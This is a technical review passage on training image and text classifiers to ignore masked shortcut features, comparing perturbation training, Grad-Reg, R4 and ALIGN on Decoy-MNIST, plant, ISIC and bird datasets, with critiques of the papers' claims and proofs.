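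*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and Kolter, 2023) analyses models whose gradients satisfy the human constraint on average over new data, not only at the training points. For linear models and two-layer networks, it shows how such constraints reduce the model class's capacity to fit random labels, which helps the models generalise. The cosine model satisfies the constraint at both training points but would violate it on new data between them.

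### When many features are irrelevant

Perturbation training has its own weakness, since the model can still rely on irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model. In their Proposition 1, D irrelevant features all equal the label y in the training data, while one relevant feature equals y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/K. Avg-Ex adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The fitted model gives each irrelevant feature a weight of 1/(D + K) and the relevant feature a weight of K/(D + K).

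With K = 4, the relevant feature's weight is 0.8 if there is one irrelevant feature and 0.01 if there are 396, which is about half the pixels in an MNIST image. Noise makes each irrelevant feature unreliable, but averaging 396 of them cancels most of the noise. Suppose that at test time the true value is 3 and every irrelevant feature is 7. The model then predicts about 3.8 with one irrelevant feature and about 6.96 with 396.

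The proof leaves out the loss on unperturbed examples, which is part of the Avg-Ex objective. Including it with equal weight reduces the relevant feature's weight further, to about 0.67 and 0.005 in the two cases. With 396 irrelevant features, raising the noise's standard deviation from 1 to about 20 would restore the weight of 0.8 in the original calculation.

Proposition 1 concerns random noise of a fixed size, and Heo and colleagues extend its lesson to worst-case training only by analogy. In their NeurIPS presentation, they say that the maximisation in worst-case training quickly gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. That is plausible for neural networks, where projected gradient descent may miss the worst change and interval bound propagation may give loose bounds.

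For a linear model, though, the exact maximum is easy to find, and the analogy fails. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) show in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that if each feature can move by up to κ, the largest possible error is the original error plus κ times the sum of the absolute weights. A total weight of 0.99 on the masked features therefore adds 0.99κ to the error, whether it rests on one feature or is spread evenly over 396. Random noise of variance 1 instead adds the sum of the squared weights to the squared error on average, which is 0.98 for one feature and 0.0025 for 396.

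Ghitu and colleagues later derived a limit on the weights of irrelevant features under bounded perturbations. The limit loosens with the square root of the number of irrelevant features. However, they perturb one feature at a time in their proof, and perturbing all of them together removes the square-root factor.

Heo and colleagues use Proposition 1 to motivate adding Grad-Reg to perturbation training. But in a linear model with squared error, Avg-Ex noise of variance σ² has exactly the same average effect as a Grad-Reg penalty with λ = σ², so Grad-Reg at a fixed strength has the same weakness as Avg-Ex when there are many irrelevant features.

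The case for combining the methods is stronger for neural networks. PGD-Ex+Grad-Reg and IBP-Ex+Grad-Reg add the gradient penalty to the perturbation objective. Grad-Reg computes the gradient exactly at each training point, however many features are masked, while the perturbation loss covers the area around that point. The first version of the paper gives another reason. IBP-Ex works better if κ starts small and grows during training, but the model may learn the shortcut while κ is small, and the shortcut is then hard to unlearn. The gradient penalty discourages the shortcut from the start of training.

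Heo and colleagues looked for this complementary effect in networks trained on digit images in which one half was irrelevant but revealed the label. The median size of the gradient on the irrelevant half was 0.0023 with Grad-Reg and 6.7 with IBP-Ex. But the median ratio of that gradient to the gradient on the digit half was 0.26 with Grad-Reg and 0.05 with IBP-Ex. Grad-Reg had suppressed the network's response to both halves, while IBP-Ex had kept the response to the digit but left some response to the shortcut. The ratio is more informative because multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant changes the size of its gradients but not its predictions. Heo and colleagues report that the combined method made both measures low.

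Even the combined method, IBP-Ex+Grad-Reg, may depend on smoothing. Ghitu and colleagues found that changing the amount of weight decay had a large effect on its accuracy.

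## How well does perturbation training work, and what has improved on it?

Heo and colleagues tested perturbation training on four image datasets, each with a known shortcut. They compared it with ordinary training, Grad-Reg, and CDEP, a 2020 method that penalises a different measure of how much the masked features contribute to a prediction.

### Results on four datasets

Each Decoy-MNIST image has a handwritten digit in one half and a solid colour in the other, with the sides chosen at random. The colour indicates the correct label in the training images but a wrong one in the test images. The mask covers the coloured half.

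The task in the plant dataset is to tell whether a leaf is healthy or has a disease that causes black spots. Earlier researchers had found that models used the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so the mask covers the background. For testing, Heo's team replaced every background with a single average colour.

ISIC contains 2,282 images of cancerous skin lesions and 19,372 of non-cancerous ones. About half of the non-cancerous images include a colourful patch beside the lesion, but none of the cancerous ones do. The mask covers the patch.

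The figures below are worst-group accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs. The groups are the ten digits, the two leaf classes, and three kinds of skin image (cancerous, non-cancerous with a patch, and non-cancerous without a patch).

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Grad-Reg | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
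| Avg-Ex | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD-Ex+Grad-Reg | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP-Ex+Grad-Reg | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Heo and colleagues say their final methods cut the error rate by 20–90% compared with the best earlier method. That is roughly right for worst-group error, which fell by about 92% on Decoy-MNIST, 37% on the plant images and 17% on ISIC in the table. PGD-Ex did slightly better on the plant images without Grad-Reg, so their claim that the combined methods beat their components on every dataset is not quite true.

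On Decoy-MNIST, adding CDEP to PGD-Ex raised worst-group accuracy from 51.4% to 64.2%, while adding Grad-Reg instead raised it to 95.8%.

The fourth dataset is a six-class part of Salient-Imagenet, a collection of photographs with marks for relevant and irrelevant regions. Here Heo's team adapted ResNet-18, a standard image network that others had already trained on a large collection of photographs. They measured relative core sensitivity,

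100 · (a − b) / (2 · min(c, 1 − c)),

where a is the accuracy with noise on the irrelevant region, b is the accuracy with noise on the rest of the image, and c is the average of the two. The best possible score is 100. Ordinary training scored 47.9, Grad-Reg 52.5, PGD-Ex 58.7 and PGD-Ex+Grad-Reg 65.0. Grad-Reg lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while the combined method lowered it only to 94.6%. The dataset had about 600 images, of which a quarter were for testing, so a single test image is worth about 0.7 points of accuracy.

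### Limits of these results

The Decoy-MNIST results depend on good settings. With PGD-Ex+Grad-Reg, worst-group accuracy ranged from 30.0% to 95.8% as the authors varied the perturbation limit and the weight of the gradient penalty. The 30.0% came from a perturbation limit of 0.1. The authors call the results broadly stable, which is fair for limits between 1 and 5, where accuracy stayed above 86% at their chosen penalty weight.

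Heo and colleagues chose their settings using validation images in which the colour no longer matched the label. Developers often have no such images.

The authors acknowledge that the plant test favours any method that ignores backgrounds. They also ran a test with random noise added to the backgrounds. With the weakest noise, PGD-Ex+Grad-Reg scored 67.2% on the worst group and Grad-Reg scored 66.1%. With the strongest noise, they scored 50.8% and 34.8%. But both tests alter the masked pixels, which is what perturbation training prepares a model for. The team had no test photographs from outside the laboratory.

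On ISIC, the gain in worst-group accuracy came largely from trading false positives for missed cancers. PGD-Ex+Grad-Reg raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it on cancerous images from 79.6% to 70.4%, so the model missed about 30% of cancers instead of 20%. This makes sense because the absence of a patch is evidence of cancer in the training data, and a model that ignores patches cannot use that evidence.

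The average accuracy across these two groups was 67.8% for ordinary training, 70.0% for PGD-Ex+Grad-Reg and 67.8% for IBP-Ex+Grad-Reg. So on images without patches, the methods barely improved the model's ability to tell cancerous lesions from harmless ones. The results also varied by several points between runs.

Training also did not remove the models' reliance on patches. When the authors painted over the patches in non-cancerous images, accuracy on those images fell from 99.6% to 82.5% with IBP-Ex+Grad-Reg and from 99.0% to 62.2% with PGD-Ex. They did not report this test for PGD-Ex+Grad-Reg, their best method on ISIC.

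The paper's text and table give inconsistent comparisons of running time. According to the text, IBP-Ex takes a tenth as long as PGD-Ex. In the table, IBP-Ex takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary training and PGD-Ex takes 4.9 times as long, so IBP-Ex is about 2.2 times as fast as PGD-Ex. PGD-Ex+Grad-Reg takes 7 times as long as ordinary training.

### R4: keeping the masked gradient small

In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues extended Grad-Reg by penalising the masked gradient throughout a region around each example, not only at the example itself. Weller was not involved, but the other two authors, Piratla and Wicker, had worked with him on the 2023 papers. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its loss for one example is

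ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m⊙ξ)‖,

where the maximum is over all changes ξ of size at most ε. The penalty is zero only if the gradient on the masked features is zero throughout the region.

R4 penalises the model f = 5(1 − cos x₂), on which Grad-Reg failed, even with a small ε, because the model's slope reaches about 0.5 within a distance of 0.1 from each training point. Perturbation training over the same distance would give a squared error of only about 0.0006. But R4, like perturbation training, misses a model that changes only between the regions it checks.

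Finding the exact maximum is again impractical for large networks, so there are three versions:

- **Rand-R4** tries random changes to the masked features and keeps the worst result. Each try needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.
- **Adv-R4** searches for the worst change with projected gradient descent.
- **Cert-R4** uses the interval method of Wicker and colleagues to compute an upper bound on the gradient over the whole region.

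The formulas printed for all three versions measure how far the gradient moves from its value at x, although the loss penalises the gradient's size. The model f = 3x₂, for example, uses only the spurious feature, but its gradient is constant, so the printed formulas would not penalise it. The strong results suggest that the mistake is in the formulas, not the code.

Ghitu and colleagues repeat the 2023 criticism that Grad-Reg needs heavy weight decay. They also argue that IBP-Ex+Grad-Reg overlooks the effect of curvature on the output. This second criticism is weak, because IBP-Ex bounds the output over the whole masked region, including any change due to curvature. A better argument for R4 is that IBP-Ex penalises little once the correct label is secure, so the model may still depend somewhat on the masked features.

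Their proof also has a gap. They assume that the masked gradient has size at most δ* throughout the region and conclude that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is also at most δ*. This doesn't follow, because a function such as 0.01 sin(100x) has a slope of at most 1 but a second derivative that reaches 100. The error remains in the published journal version.

The result doesn't need the Hessian. Suppose the mask contains only zeros and ones, and two inputs differ only in masked features. By the mean value theorem, the change in output between them equals the slope at some point on the straight line joining them times the distance. The change is therefore at most δ*ε, which is tighter than the paper's limit of δ*ε(1 + ε/2). The tighter bound requires a true upper bound on the gradient, which only Cert-R4 provides.

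### How much R4 improves on the 2023 method

Ghitu and colleagues used an easier Decoy-MNIST, with a small grey patch in one corner instead of a coloured half. They also made Decoy-DERM by adding coloured corner patches to images of skin conditions. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Reg | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
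| IBP-Ex+Grad-Reg | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

They claim in their abstract that R4 consistently reduces misclassifications by 20%. The best version of R4 for each dataset reduced worst-group error by about a quarter or more compared with the best earlier method they tested. But Cert-R4 reduced it by only 2% on ISIC, and Rand-R4 did worse than IBP-Ex+Grad-Reg on the plant images, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. They also didn't compare R4 with PGD-Ex+Grad-Reg, which had beaten IBP-Ex+Grad-Reg on Decoy-MNIST and ISIC in 2023.

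The team used the versions that need less compute for larger models. With ResNet-18 on Salient-Imagenet, Adv-R4 raised relative core sensitivity from 48.5 to 68.5, while accuracy stayed at 99.1%. Grad-Reg reached only 51.6. The team again didn't compare R4 with PGD-Ex, so the experiment doesn't show that R4 beats perturbation training on a network of this size.

For text, they used BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify film reviews. They added "spielberg" to the start of every positive training review and "jonah" to every negative one, then inserted one of the two words at random in each test review. Ordinary training scored 0.1% on the worst group, Grad-Reg 64.7% and Adv-R4 83.0%. Words cannot change by small amounts, so Adv-R4 replaces each spurious word with others from a prepared list and looks for the largest gradient. It therefore depends on having a good list.

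Ghitu and colleagues say that R4 does not constrain the relevant features. Their measurements of fragility, which is how far the gradient can move, support this on the artificial datasets. On Decoy-DERM, Cert-R4 had an average fragility of 1.3 for masked features and 454 for relevant ones. But on the plant images the figures were 89 and 98, compared with 4,011 and 4,411 for ordinary training, so Cert-R4 stabilised the gradient almost equally on all features, much as general model smoothing would. Cert-R4's accuracy also dropped sharply when they changed the number of layers in the network without retuning the method.

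### How many masks, and how accurate?

Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 works with masks on just 20% of the training examples. On Decoy-MNIST, Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy held steady as they removed masks and collapsed only when none remained.

For the other methods, the experiment is harder to interpret. When the team left weight decay unchanged, the share of examples with masks made almost no difference to their accuracy on Decoy-MNIST. This suggests that weight decay was responsible for much of that accuracy, so the team reduced it in proportion to the number of masks. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on this dataset, which makes its result more convincing. But the shortcut was always a small patch in a corner, and a few masks may be enough to teach a model about such a uniform feature.

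Coarse marks can also be enough. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) drew boxes around relevant objects, which takes less work than tracing their outlines. They rewarded models for placing more of the explanation inside the box. On a standard set of photographs, training with boxes on 25 images, or 1% of the training data, raised the share of the explanation inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points.

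A better explanation score is weak evidence when training rewards that score directly, so their test on bird photographs is more informative. In the training photographs, waterbirds always appeared against water and land birds against land. With boxes on 1% of these photographs, accuracy on waterbirds shown against land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, though the model still misclassified 44% of them.

Rao and colleagues found that enlarging the boxes by up to 50% did almost no harm with their preferred loss. Ghitu and colleagues found that enlarging their masks was the most harmful kind of error, while shrinking them had little effect. The two results agree, because the boxes mark relevant features and the masks mark irrelevant ones. In both cases, failing to mark part of the background as irrelevant was safer than marking part of the object as irrelevant.

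A developer could instead let software draw the masks. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced ALIGN, a method that trains a small mask-drawing network alongside the classifier. This network learns to keep regions from which the classifier can confidently predict the label and leave out regions from which it cannot. The classifier then learns to match its explanations to these masks.

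On three of four sets of photographs, ALIGN was more accurate than the same system without masks, and it was slightly less accurate on the fourth. Masks from Segment Anything, a general-purpose program for outlining objects, lowered accuracy on all four. But ALIGN isn't given human knowledge of which features are irrelevant. If a hospital tag lets the classifier predict the label confidently, training favors masks that keep the tag.

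Pukdee and colleagues' 2023 theory helps explain when masks reduce the need for labelled data. A mask is useful to the extent that it rules out functions that could otherwise fit the labels. For example, if a person marks 392 of a linear model's 784 features as irrelevant, the model has half as many weights to learn. In ordinary least squares, the extra error from estimating the weights is roughly proportional to their number divided by the number of examples, so half as many examples would give about the same accuracy.

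One mask is enough for a linear model because its gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient varies across inputs, so a mask on one example may reveal little about another. Masking a feature that the model would have ignored anyway doesn't help.

### Shortcuts that nobody marks

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analysed what happens when training removes some shortcuts but leaves others that nobody has marked. In his simplified linear model, each feature adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the correct label, and the prediction is right if the total is positive.

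Suppose a model gives signs of disease in an x-ray a weight of 3, and gives two shortcuts, a hospital tag and the look of the scanner, weights of 4 and 2. If a patient's tag points to the wrong answer but the scanner points to the right one, the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the model is right. If training removes the scanner's influence, the total becomes −1 and the model is wrong. For patients whose tag and scanner both point to the wrong answer, the same training raises the total from −3 to −1, which is still wrong. Alavi proved that, in this setting, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can make the model fail on other groups.

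He found the same pattern with real photographs of birds that had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. He trained on images in which he had replaced the shortcut at random, instead of using masks. Removing only the background shortcut raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

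Errors in the edited images greatly reduced accuracy. Alavi deliberately swapped the bird for one of the other class in 5% of the images but kept the old label. With only the background shortcut removed, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. AI-generated edits were also not yet reliable. On a standard version of the bird dataset, they raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% with ordinary training to 80.0%, while exact edits raised it to 94.0%. On photographs of faces, where gender was the shortcut for hair colour, they brought no improvement.
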